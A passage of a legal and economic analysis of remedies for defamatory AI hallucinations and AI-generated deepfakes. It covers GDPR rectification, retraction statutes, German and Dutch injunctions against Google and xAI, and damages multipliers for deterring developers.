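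The Irish regulator may first have to decide whether a hallucination is personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement looks fictional or factual, and the story about Holmen, with his full name and home town, plainly looked factual. OpenAI can also argue that nobody knows how to make a language model accurate about everyone. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a task force of European regulators took the view in 2024 that the duty of accuracy covers a chatbot's output and that technical difficulty does not remove it.

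It is less clear what OpenAI would have to do if it lost. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) observes that rectification assumes someone can locate the error, which is rarely possible in a system that composes each answer afresh. noyb maintains that hiding a falsehood from users is not enough, because the GDPR also covers data inside the company. That argument is strong when the falsehood is a wrong date of birth in a database, but weaker when it is a story that the model may never have stored.

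A regulator could avoid this dispute by testing what the system produces. Suppose a chatbot accuses Holmen in one answer out of every 100. Someone who asks about him 20 times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing the accusation. After 300 questions, that chance falls to about 5 percent. An order could require OpenAI to run several hundred questions in different wordings and languages, and to repeat the test with each new model. The tests would show whether the chatbot still produced the falsehood, and no one would have to establish where it came from.

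### Retraction, reply and published judgments

None of this reaches the people who read the falsehood before the developer fixed it. Many American states addressed that problem for newspapers long ago with retraction statutes, which reduce what a publisher owes if it promptly corrects a mistake. In California, a person defamed by a newspaper or broadcaster has 20 days after learning of the statement to demand a correction. If the publisher issues one within three weeks of the demand, about as prominently as the original, the person can recover only financial losses.

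California's statute covers news organizations, and a court might well decide that a chatbot isn't one. The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a 1993 model law, applies to all publishers, and North Dakota, Texas and Washington have adopted versions of it. The act requires a correction that is reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the falsehood. A newspaper can meet that standard by printing a notice on the same page a week later. A chatbot's audience for one accusation might be 40 strangers who will never ask about the nurse again, and a notice on the developer's website would reach none of them.

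A right of reply lets the injured person answer in her own words. In Germany, a newspaper that makes a factual claim about someone must generally print her factual response, and she doesn't have to prove that the claim was false. The US Supreme Court ruled out a similar right against American newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), when it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates space to answer attacks. Justice William Brennan added that the decision did not settle whether a state could require a retraction once someone had proved defamation. A developer could attach the nurse's reply to later answers about her, but that would introduce the accusation to people who had never heard it.

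Under section 12 of the Defamation Act 2013, an English court that rules for the claimant can order the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. The two sides try to agree on the wording and on where and when it will appear, and the judge decides if they can't. A judge could presumably order Google to display such a summary above the search results for a person's name for several months. That would be unusually strong vindication, because readers would learn what the court had found in the same place they had read the falsehood. But the claimant has to win first, and the same Act requires proof that the statement caused serious harm or was likely to. Holmen would struggle to prove this because he doesn't know of any reader who believed the story.

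A declaratory judgment is a ruling that a statement was false, without damages. Ireland's Defamation Act 2009 offers one, but a claimant who applies for it gives up any other claim over the same statement. In the United States, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, proposed a bill in 1985 that would have let public figures ask a court to rule on truth alone, without proving actual malice, but Congress never passed it. This remedy would have suited many of the plaintiffs in the Iowa study, who mainly wanted the record corrected. It would also spare Robby Starbuck from proving actual malice, the hardest part of his case against Google, and would cost Google almost nothing beyond legal fees.

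### How well corrections work on people

People can keep relying on a claim after learning it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The effect was weaker when the correction offered another explanation, such as arson. The nurse has the same difficulty here as with model editing, because "she did not kill a patient" gives the reader no better explanation of why anyone thought she had.

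Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with more than 6,500 participants in 2020 and found that corrections removed most of the influence of misinformation, but not quite all of it. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the falsehood, and less well when the falsehood had come from a credible source or when time had passed. If this holds for chatbots, the correction should come from the developer, and soon.

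Beliefs may recover more fully than attitudes. The political scientist Emily Thorson showed people a damaging claim about a fictional politician and then corrected it, in some cases immediately. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), she reports that participants accepted the correction but still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the claim. In 2020, however, Ullrich Ecker and Arianne Rodricks found in experiments that a clearly retracted false allegation had no lasting effect on how people said they judged the accused person. But participants in such studies have no reason to be cautious. An employer with thirty applicants may reject the nurse over slight unease that would barely register on a rating scale.

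Visual fakes may be harder to correct than written claims. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of a person confessing to wrongdoing and warned some viewers that the video was fake. They report that the content affected judgments of guilt even among people who believed the warning.

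Chatbots can be good at correcting people. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a short conversation with one reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the change lasted at least two months. But a person who has already absorbed a falsehood may never ask whether it is true. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises. Models that reliably corrected a premise when asked about it directly often failed to correct it when it appeared inside an ordinary task. If a manager asks for help with a letter rejecting the nurse "because of the patient's death," the chatbot may write the letter without correcting the claim.

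### What an apology adds

Research on apologies mostly measures whether the injured person is satisfied, not whether readers think better of her. In 2003 the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and had offered to cover their costs. With no apology, 52 percent were inclined to accept the money, compared with 73 percent when the cyclist took full responsibility and 35 percent when he expressed sympathy but admitted nothing. Many more people were unsure in the last case. Companies usually prefer to express sympathy without admitting fault. Google came close to this after Wolf River sued, when it said that mistakes can happen with new technology.

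Experiments with real customers give conflicting results on whether an apology can replace money. In a German study, a large eBay seller asked unhappy buyers to withdraw their bad reviews. About 45 percent agreed after an apology, roughly twice the share that agreed in return for a few euros. A much larger experiment with 1.5 million Uber passengers whose rides had run late found that an apology did little unless a coupon came with it, and that repeated apologies could make matters worse. A late ride is trivial compared with a false accusation of murder, so a court can't use either result to decide how much an apology is worth. But the finding on repetition fits James Keene's complaint that the false statements continued after Google apologized.

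A chatbot's apology is worth even less. When Grok generated an apology for the lead plaintiff in the class action, nobody at xAI had accepted responsibility.

### Notifying the users who saw the falsehood

A developer may be able to write to the people who read the false statement, which a newspaper never could. It would search its stored conversations for the nurse's name, pick out the answers that accused her, and send each of those users a short correction. Twitter did something similar in 2018, when it notified hundreds of thousands of Americans that they had followed or interacted with accounts linked to Russian propaganda.

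European law may already require AI developers to notify users who received false output about someone. When a company rectifies or erases a person's data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A user who received a false answer seems to fit the regulation's definition of a recipient. One request in Holmen's complaint has a heading about OpenAI notifying all recipients of the output, but the text below it covers only a temporary limit on processing his data. No regulator appears to have ordered an AI developer to send such a notice.

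A correction would not reach some readers, who may have used the chatbot without an account, deleted the conversation, or read the answer in another company's product. A manager who passed the story on to colleagues would have to pass on the correction too.

The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they don't expect the company to go through those conversations on behalf of a stranger. A developer can meet part of this objection by having software do the search and by never telling the nurse which users asked about her. Courts have already accepted larger intrusions. In late 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million anonymized conversations in their copyright lawsuit, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026 over OpenAI's privacy objections.

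Anonymizing the results removes only some of the danger, because police forces, jealous husbands' lawyers and authoritarian governments would still want to use a tool that can find everyone who has asked about a named person. The notice can also do harm. A woman who has been quietly checking whether her partner has a criminal record would not want a message about him to appear on a shared tablet. Placing the correction inside the original conversation would be safer, since she would see it only if she went back, but many users never would. Requiring a court or regulator to confirm the falsehood before any search would also keep people from using the procedure to spread denials of things they did.

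Developers have little reason to notify readers voluntarily, because a company that finds 40 people who read the accusation has produced the proof of publication that the nurse needs to sue it. A retraction statute could change that by limiting her recovery to proven financial losses if the developer promptly notified those 40 people. Searching its logs would then be cheaper for the developer than not searching. The nurse would give up damages for her distress and humiliation, but the hospitals would learn that she had never killed anyone.

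## Court orders to stop an AI system repeating a harm

A developer can promise the nurse that its chatbot will stop accusing her, and lose nothing if the chatbot repeats the accusation a month later. Under an injunction, the developer faces a penalty for each breach. Because the order concerns the future, she may not have to prove how much the accusation has already harmed her.

An injunction generally binds only the parties to the lawsuit, so one against OpenAI would not stop Google's system from making the same accusation. Even a website that still carries the statement may not have to remove it. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had sued only the person who reviewed her on Yelp, not Yelp itself. A lower court found the reviews defamatory, but California's Supreme Court ruled that Yelp did not have to remove them.

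### The American rule against banning a libel

For most of American history, courts awarded damages for a libel but would not forbid it. In *Brandreth v. Lance* (1839), a seller of patent pills asked New York's chancellor to stop the publication of a mocking account of his life. The chancellor refused because he thought doing so would infringe the liberty of the press. Later judges summarized the rule as "equity will not enjoin a libel" (equity is the branch of law that injunctions come from). They reasoned that damages were enough and that a jury should decide whether a statement was true.

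The constitutional objection to such an order is that it is a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that a judge had used to shut a newspaper for its attacks on local officials. A speaker who faces only damages can publish and then defend what she said in court. But if she violates an injunction, she generally can't defend herself by showing that it was unconstitutional, so even a mistaken order keeps her quiet until a court lifts it.

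Defenders of injunctions reply that most of this danger disappears once a court has held a full trial and found a statement false, because the speaker has had a chance to prove it true. They add that damages mean little to a defendant with no money, and that many people who defame others online have none. California's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007). The trial judge had found a woman's accusations about a neighbourhood bar defamatory, and the court let him forbid her to repeat them as long as she could still complain to the authorities.

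The legal scholar David Ardia traced the decline of the old rule against injunctions in defamation cases in *Freedom of Speech, Defamation, and Injunctions* (2013). He would allow an order only after full adjudication, and only against false statements on matters of private concern. Eugene Volokh's *Anti-Libel Injunctions* (2019) focuses more on how an order is enforced. Someone who breaches an injunction can go to jail, so the order works like a criminal libel law for one person, and Volokh wants that person to have protections like those of a criminal trial. He prefers an order that forbids repeating the statement only if it is still libelous, so a court must find it false again before punishing anyone.

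Texas has accepted only part of this. Its Supreme Court held in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014) that a judge may order someone to delete a post found to be defamatory but may not forbid similar statements in future, because a statement that is false today may be true or harmless in another context. A deletion order is nearly useless against a chatbot, because there is no post to delete. X's terms of service specify Texas law, so a person defamed by Grok could face this problem.

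No claimant appears to have won an American trial over an AI hallucination yet, so judges have not had to apply these rules to a developer. The prior-restraint objection looks weaker in such a case because the order does not silence a human author, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects generated text. Delay is the larger problem. If the nurse can get an order only after a full trial, the chatbot may keep repeating the accusation for years.

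### Google and the two Munich publishers

German judges routinely ban false statements. Anyone who suffers an unlawful attack on their reputation can demand that it stop, whether or not the speaker was careless. A court will presume that a speaker who has made a statement once may repeat it. The speaker can end the dispute by signing a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition. If the speaker refuses, the claimant can ask for a preliminary injunction, which a court may grant within weeks.

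On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted such an order against Google (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house with an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On 20 January, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to two companies they had no connection with, and accused them of trapping customers in subscriptions and repeatedly changing names to avoid identification. Six days later, the same search produced a different text with a new accusation, about bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, which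 was about another business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day, saying it could not process a complaint sent to that email address. It pointed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the search still produced much the same accusations. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Under German precedent, a search engine operator has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't check every page it links to and the internet would be hard to use without search engines. The judges accepted that rule for links but refused to apply it to the overviews, which answered the question in their own words, under their own headings, and included advice on what to do. Above all, the overviews contained claims that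 none of the linked pages made. The court held that Google was responsible for the text because it offered the AI and only it could influence the algorithms. Google could also have compared the overview with its sources, but it had not done so even after the complaints.

The court also argued, on practical grounds, that if the overview were not Google's statement, it would be nobody's. The publishers could not sue the law firm for an accusation it had never made, and Google would have to act only on obvious violations. The publishers would therefore have no remedy for a falsehood that took some work to disprove.

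Google also said that users know AI-generated information can be wrong and can check it by following the links. The judges answered with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The judges also observed that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Their reasoning is a better answer to a general disclaimer than American courts have given so far.

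The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, and the judgment does not depend on their having lost customers. Google had to show that the factual accusations that damaged their reputation were true. It produced bad customer reviews, but the court found that these concerned poor service, not tricking people into subscriptions. The publishers submitted a sworn statement to disprove the link to the two other companies. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the statement came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association.

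Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. If it does not pay, or if the court prefers detention to a fine, its managers could be detained for up to six months. Any fine would go to the state. The judgment awards the publishers no damages, although Google must pay 80 percent of the court costs. The ruling relies on a company's right to its business reputation, since the GDPR protects only natural persons. A private person should have at least as strong a claim, because the German constitution also protects her dignity.

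Google wanted the court to limit the ban to Germany. The judges refused, because other EU countries have to recognize such an order. American courts probably would not recognize it, because a 2010 federal statute, the SPEECH Act, stops them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that protect speech less than the First Amendment does.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said on 12 June it would appeal, describing the case as about "specific and narrow errors". No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December. Germany's highest civil court does not hear appeals over preliminary injunctions, so it can settle the question only if someone brings a full lawsuit.

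### Orders in Hamburg and refusals in Frankfurt and Berlin

The Munich case took almost four months from the first complaint to the judgment, which is slow for a German injunction. xAI faced an order within seven weeks of a post by its chatbot, Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state funding, including Campact, a campaigning group funded by private donations. LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim on 23 September without a hearing. xAI could have responded but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges did not accept that readers discount a post because an AI wrote it, since Grok described its own answers as based on facts. They held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account.

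Because the order is made so quickly, it vindicates the claimant less. The Hamburg court treated the claim as untrue because Campact denied it and xAI stayed silent, which is much weaker than a finding made after both sides have called witnesses. The main proceedings were still pending when heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported on the order. A quick order is also risky for the claimant, because under German law she must compensate the other side for the loss the injunction caused if it turns out to have been unjustified from the start, even if she acted in good faith.

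A claimant can lose just as quickly. In July 2025 a group of plastic surgeons asked a Frankfurt court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement. One sentence said that surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outside the body. They actually loosen the ligaments that hold it in place, as the next bullet points correctly described. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges read the overview as a whole, found it "ultimately not false" and refused the order six weeks after the surgeons applied.

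The Frankfurt judges considered the whole overview, while the Munich judges assumed that many people don't read to the end. The two rulings can both be right, because the correction in the Frankfurt case appeared in the same box as the misleading sentence, whereas Google's links in the Munich case led to other pages. The surgeons also sued under competition law, arguing that Google was abusing its dominance of search. The Frankfurt court thought that a plainly false overview might well break that law, which gives companies another route to an injunction, but the nurse could not use it.

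Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) seemed to take the opposite view of the same product. The court refused a perfume distributor's request that Google stop naming its brands in AI answers about cheap imitations. It held that Google did not steer what the text said and merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* doubts this, since the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. But the Berlin case was about trade marks, which a company infringes only by using them in its own commercial communication. The overviews also seem to have summarized the linked pages fairly accurately. Someone falsely accused in an AI answer therefore has better reason to cite the Munich judgment.

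### How close a new answer must be

A newspaper ordered to stop printing a sentence can delete it, but a chatbot's developer has no fixed sentence to delete and so has to know which future answers would breach the order. If a court orders a developer to stop its chatbot from repeating that a nurse killed a patient, the order could cover those exact words, anything with the same meaning, or any statement about the nurse.

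| What the chatbot writes next | Order against the exact words | Order against the meaning | Order against any statement about her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "She killed a patient." | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| "A patient died after she gave a deliberate overdose." | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| "Police questioned her about a patient's death." | No breach | Arguable | Breach |
| "She stole drugs from the ward." | No breach | No breach | Breach |
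| "A court found that she had harmed nobody." | No breach | No breach | Breach |

An order against repeating the exact words is easy to obey but would barely protect her, because the model may never produce that sentence again. An order against any statement about her would be easy to check, but it would have the same drawbacks as OpenAI's name filter, and American courts would be unlikely to allow it. A California judge once ordered a man who had picketed the lawyer Johnnie Cochran never to speak about him in public again. The US Supreme Court threw out that order in *Tory v. Cochran* (2005) because Cochran had since died, which greatly weakened any justification it had.

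The remaining option is to define the ban by the statement's meaning. The Munich order paraphrases eight accusations against the first publisher and seven against the second, and attaches pictures of the overviews. Google objected that the order was too vague because it didn't specify any search terms, but the judges thought the pictures made the ban clear enough. German courts generally read such orders as covering any statement with the same core meaning, so a company can't avoid the ban by changing a few words.

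Judges can still disagree about what the core is. The Munich publishers also asked the court to ban the accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused because it found no such statement in either overview and thought that readers could at most infer it. But the overview of 20 January, as LG München I (2026) reproduces it, ended by warning anyone dealing with Verlagshaus24 about a known scam that "sells subscriptions in a dubious way" and collects debts. Perhaps the judges thought that the sentence described the scam and not the company, but few customers would notice the difference. Three judges read the sentence so narrowly that an engineer has little hope of predicting how a court will classify a new one.

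In the United States, that uncertainty would favour the developer. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail, and the Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a judge should not hold anyone in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order covered what they did. There would probably be such doubt about the police interview in the table, and there might be even about the overdose if the order were badly drafted.

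An order against the meaning seems the best of the three, but it protects the nurse only from the accusation she already knows about. She would have to go back to court over the accusation about stolen drugs. An order listing all 22 statements in Robby Starbuck's lawsuit would likewise not cover any new false statement. A judge could add a general ban on false accusations of crime, but then the developer would learn that a statement was false only when a court punished it, and a careful company would block true reports as well.

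### Finding and proving a breach

Campact found the claim about its funding because Grok's replies appear publicly on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Anyone can also repeat a Google search. The Munich publishers submitted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a whole page of results. Google said it could not know whether the overviews had appeared, but the court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary order.

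Google also pointed out that the disputed texts were gone, and by then the overview for the same search warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The judges replied that similar texts could reappear as long as the system kept writing new answers, and that Google had not signed a promise to pay if they did. The variation in the system's answers therefore helped the publishers get the order, although it also makes such an order hard to obey.

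Enforcing the order would be harder. To have Google fined, the publishers must prove a specific new violation, and German courts require fault for a fine, though they did not for the order itself. Suppose an overview next March accuses Verlagshaus24 of running subscription traps. If Google had only waited for the old text to disappear, a fine would be likely. If it had tested the search every week in many wordings and blocked every version it found, it could argue that it had done all that anyone could reasonably expect. Requiring fault seems right for a system that nobody can make perfectly accurate, but it means Google could avoid a fine even if the publishers proved a repetition.

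The nurse will have much less evidence if the chatbot repeats the accusation in a private conversation. If a hospital manager reads it and tells nobody, she will never learn that the developer has breached the order. She can ask the chatbot about herself and save a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake, and the developer will want to know what she typed beforehand. Asking "Did she kill a patient?" is a fair test because a suspicious employer might ask it, but asking for a crime story with her as the villain is not, because the story would not be a statement of fact. Her evidence would be stronger if a witness asked a few ordinary questions and recorded the whole session.

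A judge could avoid some of these arguments by ordering the kind of repeated testing that a regulator could require in Holmen's case, with the results going to an independent examiner. The developer might also have to save any answer that contains the nurse's name. Judges already appoint monitors to check whether companies and prisons comply with complicated injunctions. A monitor would cost far more than blocking one accusation, so appointing one makes sense when a developer faces thousands of complaints, but hardly at all for the nurse alone.

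### Orders about a copied face or voice

A court can define a ban on copying a person's face more easily than a ban on an accusation, because an accusation can be reworded. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court temporarily barred a group of sellers and websites, and any unknown people doing the same, from exploiting the Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and manner of speaking for commercial gain, including with AI. The order also covered "jhakaas", a slang word for "fantastic" that he made famous. This is close to a ban on any use of his identity, but the court left room for news, criticism and satire. It protected him before he had identified everyone who was copying him, which American courts rarely do.

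Kapoor's order protects one famous man who could afford to seek it. On 26 March 2026, an Amsterdam court issued a broader order, barring Grok from generating or distributing nude images of people without their consent, and sexual images of children, in the Netherlands. It also protects people who don't yet know that anyone has made such images of them. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) explains that the claimant was Offlimits, a charity that works against online sexual abuse, so no victim had to put her name to the case or show her pictures to a judge.

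The penalty is €100,000 for each day that xAI or either of two companies that run X fails to comply, so Offlimits does not have to show how many images Grok made on a given day. It would still need evidence that Grok had produced a prohibited image, and many users keep their images private. Penalties are capped at €10 million per company, which a company would reach after 100 days of non-compliance.

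## How large must liability be to change a developer's decisions?

The penalty in the Amsterdam order against Grok is capped at €10 million per company. If xAI could prevent the prohibited images for €2 million, the penalty would give it a good reason to do so. If prevention cost €40 million, a company that cared only about money would pay the penalty instead, at least until a court set a higher one. The same reasoning applies to damages and fines.

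### When a safeguard pays for itself

The standard economic model assumes that a developer tries to minimize its total costs, including its expected liability, which is the sum payable times the chance of having to pay it. The developer adds a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the expected liability it removes.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot defames 10,000 people a year and does $20,000 of harm to each, or $200 million in all. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year, perhaps software that checks every accusation against its cited source, would prevent 90 percent of that harm. Spending $30 million to prevent $180 million of harm is worthwhile for society, but the developer weighs the $30 million only against the damages it would avoid paying.

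| Victims who recover their loss | Liability without the safeguard | Liability with it | Saving | Does the developer build it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | $2 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | No |
| 10 percent | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million | No |
| 20 percent | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million | Yes |
| 100 percent | $200 million | $20 million | $180 million | Yes |

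The developer breaks even when one in six victims, or about 17 percent, recovers damages, because one-sixth of $180 million is $30 million.

A developer might also build the safeguard to keep its customers. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure adds to liability when a product hurts its buyers. That pressure is weak here because the person harmed may not be a customer. A nurse whom a chatbot accuses of killing a patient may never have used the chatbot, and the hospital manager who believes the accusation has no reason to cancel his subscription.

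### Why so few victims recover

A recovery rate of 1 percent is close to the rate in medicine. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee 2021) reports that only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of those receive money. These patients at least know that something went wrong, which people harmed by an AI system may not.

A victim's chance of recovering damages is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that one in five of the 10,000 victims finds out what the chatbot told other people, one in four of those sues, and one in five of those wins. Then 2,000 people find out, 500 sue and 100 recover damages.

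Most victims never bring a claim because chatbots answer in private. Many of the rest have claims too small for a lawyer to take. A lawyer who takes a third of a $20,000 award earns less than $7,000, which won't cover the cost of a contested defamation case. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI tools that give legal advice, describes how the cost of proving liability leaves the law systematically underenforced. It adds that providers often limit their liability by contract, as X does with its $100 cap.

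Lawsuits can cost a developer money even when the claimants lose. If each of the 500 suits cost $100,000 to defend, the safeguard would save $45 million in legal fees, and the developer would build it for that reason alone. So far, though, only a handful of people have sued over hallucinations.

Rules about fault lower the chance of liability further, although a negligence rule can work well in theory. A court should find a developer careless for leaving out a $30 million safeguard that would prevent $180 million of harm. A developer that built the safeguard would escape all liability, even to the 1,000 people it still defames, so the break-even rate falls to 15 percent. But the claimant has to find out that the safeguard exists and what it costs, and the developer has that information. The actual malice rule is worse because it gives developers a reason not to look for falsehoods.

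If courts decided that Section 230 covers generated text, developers would be immune from these claims. Raising the damages available, even to a billion dollars per victim, would then add nothing to their expected liability, because no victim could win.

### Multiplying damages

If most victims recover nothing, a court could make up the shortfall by awarding more to the few who win. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the best-known version of this argument. If a developer causes harm H and has a probability p of having to pay damages D, its expected payment is p × D. For that to equal the harm, the court must set D at H ÷ p.

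If each victim has a 1 percent chance of recovering damages, the multiplier is 100, and each of the 100 successful claimants receives $2 million. The developer then pays $200 million, exactly the harm it caused, and the safeguard saves it $180 million. If every victim recovered, the multiplier would be one. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability, though they see a separate case for using them to take away the satisfaction people get from malicious acts.

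A multiplier of 17, or about $333,000 for each successful claimant, would be enough to make the developer build this safeguard. The full multiplier matters for expensive safeguards. One that cost $170 million and prevented $180 million of harm would be worth building, but the developer would build it only if it had to pay for nearly all of the harm.

In *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, Hylton and Miceli (2005) point out a drawback of the rule. Larger awards attract more lawsuits, so the chance of paying rises with the multiplier. If a $2 million award persuaded all 2,000 victims who knew about the falsehood to sue, and one in five still won, the developer would owe $800 million, four times the harm. A multiplier of 25 would make the total equal the harm, because the 400 winners would receive $500,000 each. To choose the multiplier, a judge would have to predict how many people would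 sue, and nobody has the data to do that for chatbots.

Hylton and Miceli use data on American litigation from the 1980s and later to roughly estimate that the right multiplier for tort law as a whole is about two. That is probably too low for hallucinations. Their model assumes that victims can identify who injured them and fail to sue only because suing is expensive, but many victims of hallucinations never learn that anything happened.

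Hylton and Miceli also show that deterrence can cost more than it saves. In one of their examples, an accident does $100 of harm, and taking care costs $20 and cuts the chance of an accident from 75 to 25 percent. A lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims can sue, injurers take care, and the average total cost is $75.50. If they can't, nobody takes care and the average is $75, so barring the claims saves society 50 cents. Goldberg and Zipursky would object that this gives no weight to a victim's power to make the wrongdoer answer, and Hylton and Miceli accept that anyone who puts correcting wrongs first would choose the higher multiplier.

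The multiplier fits even less well with Hershovitz's idea that an award shows how seriously a court takes the wrong. A woman whom a chatbot defamed in a public post might receive $20,000, while another might receive $2 million for the same accusation because the chatbot made it in private conversations, where it was harder to discover. The difference would reflect how easily the developer could have escaped liability, but the first woman could reasonably take it as an insult.

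### Ways to raise the bill

Legislatures and courts can make a developer pay more in several ways. The table applies each to the worked example, treating a year's harm as one case.

| Method | Would the developer build the $30 million safeguard? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class action with fixed damages | Not at $1,000 for each victim, which comes to $10 million. It would at anything above about $3,300, if the class was sure to win | Someone has to identify the victims, and their claims need enough in common |
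| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | Not if 1 percent of victims recover, because the saving is $18 million. It would if 2 percent do | Claimants often have to prove actual malice |
| Disgorgement of the cost it avoided | No, unless it was certain to lose, because the most it could pay is the $30 million it saved | Does nothing about the low chance of paying |
| Fine of 4 percent of a $10 billion turnover | Yes, if the chance of the $400 million fine was above 7.5 percent and the safeguard removed it | Regulators seldom impose the maximum |
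| Penalty of $100,000 a day | Yes, if it would otherwise pay for a whole year, which comes to $36.5 million. Not with a cap of $10 million | Somebody has to find and prove the breach |

Class actions are best suited to small claims, because one legal team can represent 10,000 people. They work when a company scans everyone's face in the same way, but work badly when a chatbot invents a different crime for each person. After *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a federal court would also exclude anyone if nobody else had read the accusation against them.

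A fine based on turnover can be large enough to make up for a low chance of paying, but the chance still matters. Under the GDPR, a company with $10 billion in revenue can be fined up to 4 percent of turnover, or $400 million. If it thought its risk was about the same as the 1.3 percent of GDPR cases that ended in a fine, it would put the expected cost of that maximum fine at $5.2 million.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages in ways that conflict with the multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times compensation would be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. The multiplier comes close to doing that, since most of a $2 million award would represent harm to other people. But the Court said in *BMW v. Gore* (1996)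 that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect or its value is hard to measure, and both are true of a false accusation in a private chat.

The Supreme Court set a stricter limit for maritime law in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), capping punitive damages at the amount of compensatory damages. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticizes the Court for deriving that cap from the median ratio in samples of past verdicts. A median of past awards can't show what would deter anyone. Some economists, including Viscusi (1998) in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, doubt that punitive damages against companies are useful at all. Polinsky and Shavell point out that shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the employees responsible escape it. That is a good objection to punitive damages as punishment but a weaker one to their use as a deterrent,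 because shareholders can press managers to avoid the next award.

### Image generators as defective products

A student gains little from larger awards if she can sue only the boy who made a fake nude of her, because he can't pay them. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue in *Deepfake Liability* that she should be able to sue the company behind the image generator for selling a product with a defective design.

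Courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and treat a product as defective if it lacks a safety measure that was worth its cost. A judge or jury would therefore make the calculation in the worked example using the whole harm, not just the part the company expected to pay for. The company would owe a duty to anyone it could foresee its product hurting, including people who never used it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the company to a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable even though a child pulls the trigger.

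They want generators to prevent users from creating sexual deepfakes of real people instantly and anonymously. A company could put a hidden watermark in each sexual image that identifies the user who made it. It could also accept only text prompts for such images, so that nobody could upload a classmate's photograph. A company that installed reasonable safeguards would owe nothing if someone got around them. Determined users would still do so, but the extra effort should deter most people who make these images casually. Harmless requests, such as for a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, would need no restrictions.

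Accepting only text is a better safeguard than adding a watermark. A model that has never seen the student's photograph can't reproduce her face from her name, although it might be able to reproduce a film star's. A watermark might deter the boy if he knows about it, but if he makes the picture anyway, it only helps the student identify him, and she again has to sue a child. *Deepfake Liability* also leaves open whether one safeguard would be enough. If traceability alone were enough, a company could sell sexual deepfakes of real people as long as it kept a record of who had ordered them.

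The proposal faces several legal objections:

- **Software may not be a product.** An influential American definition covers only "tangible personal property". But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app. A new EU directive counts software as a product, for items that reach the market after 9 December 2026.
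- **Somebody else made the picture.** The company will say that the user's choice breaks the link between its design and the harm. The playground comparison answers this fairly well now that everyone in the industry knows how people misuse these tools.
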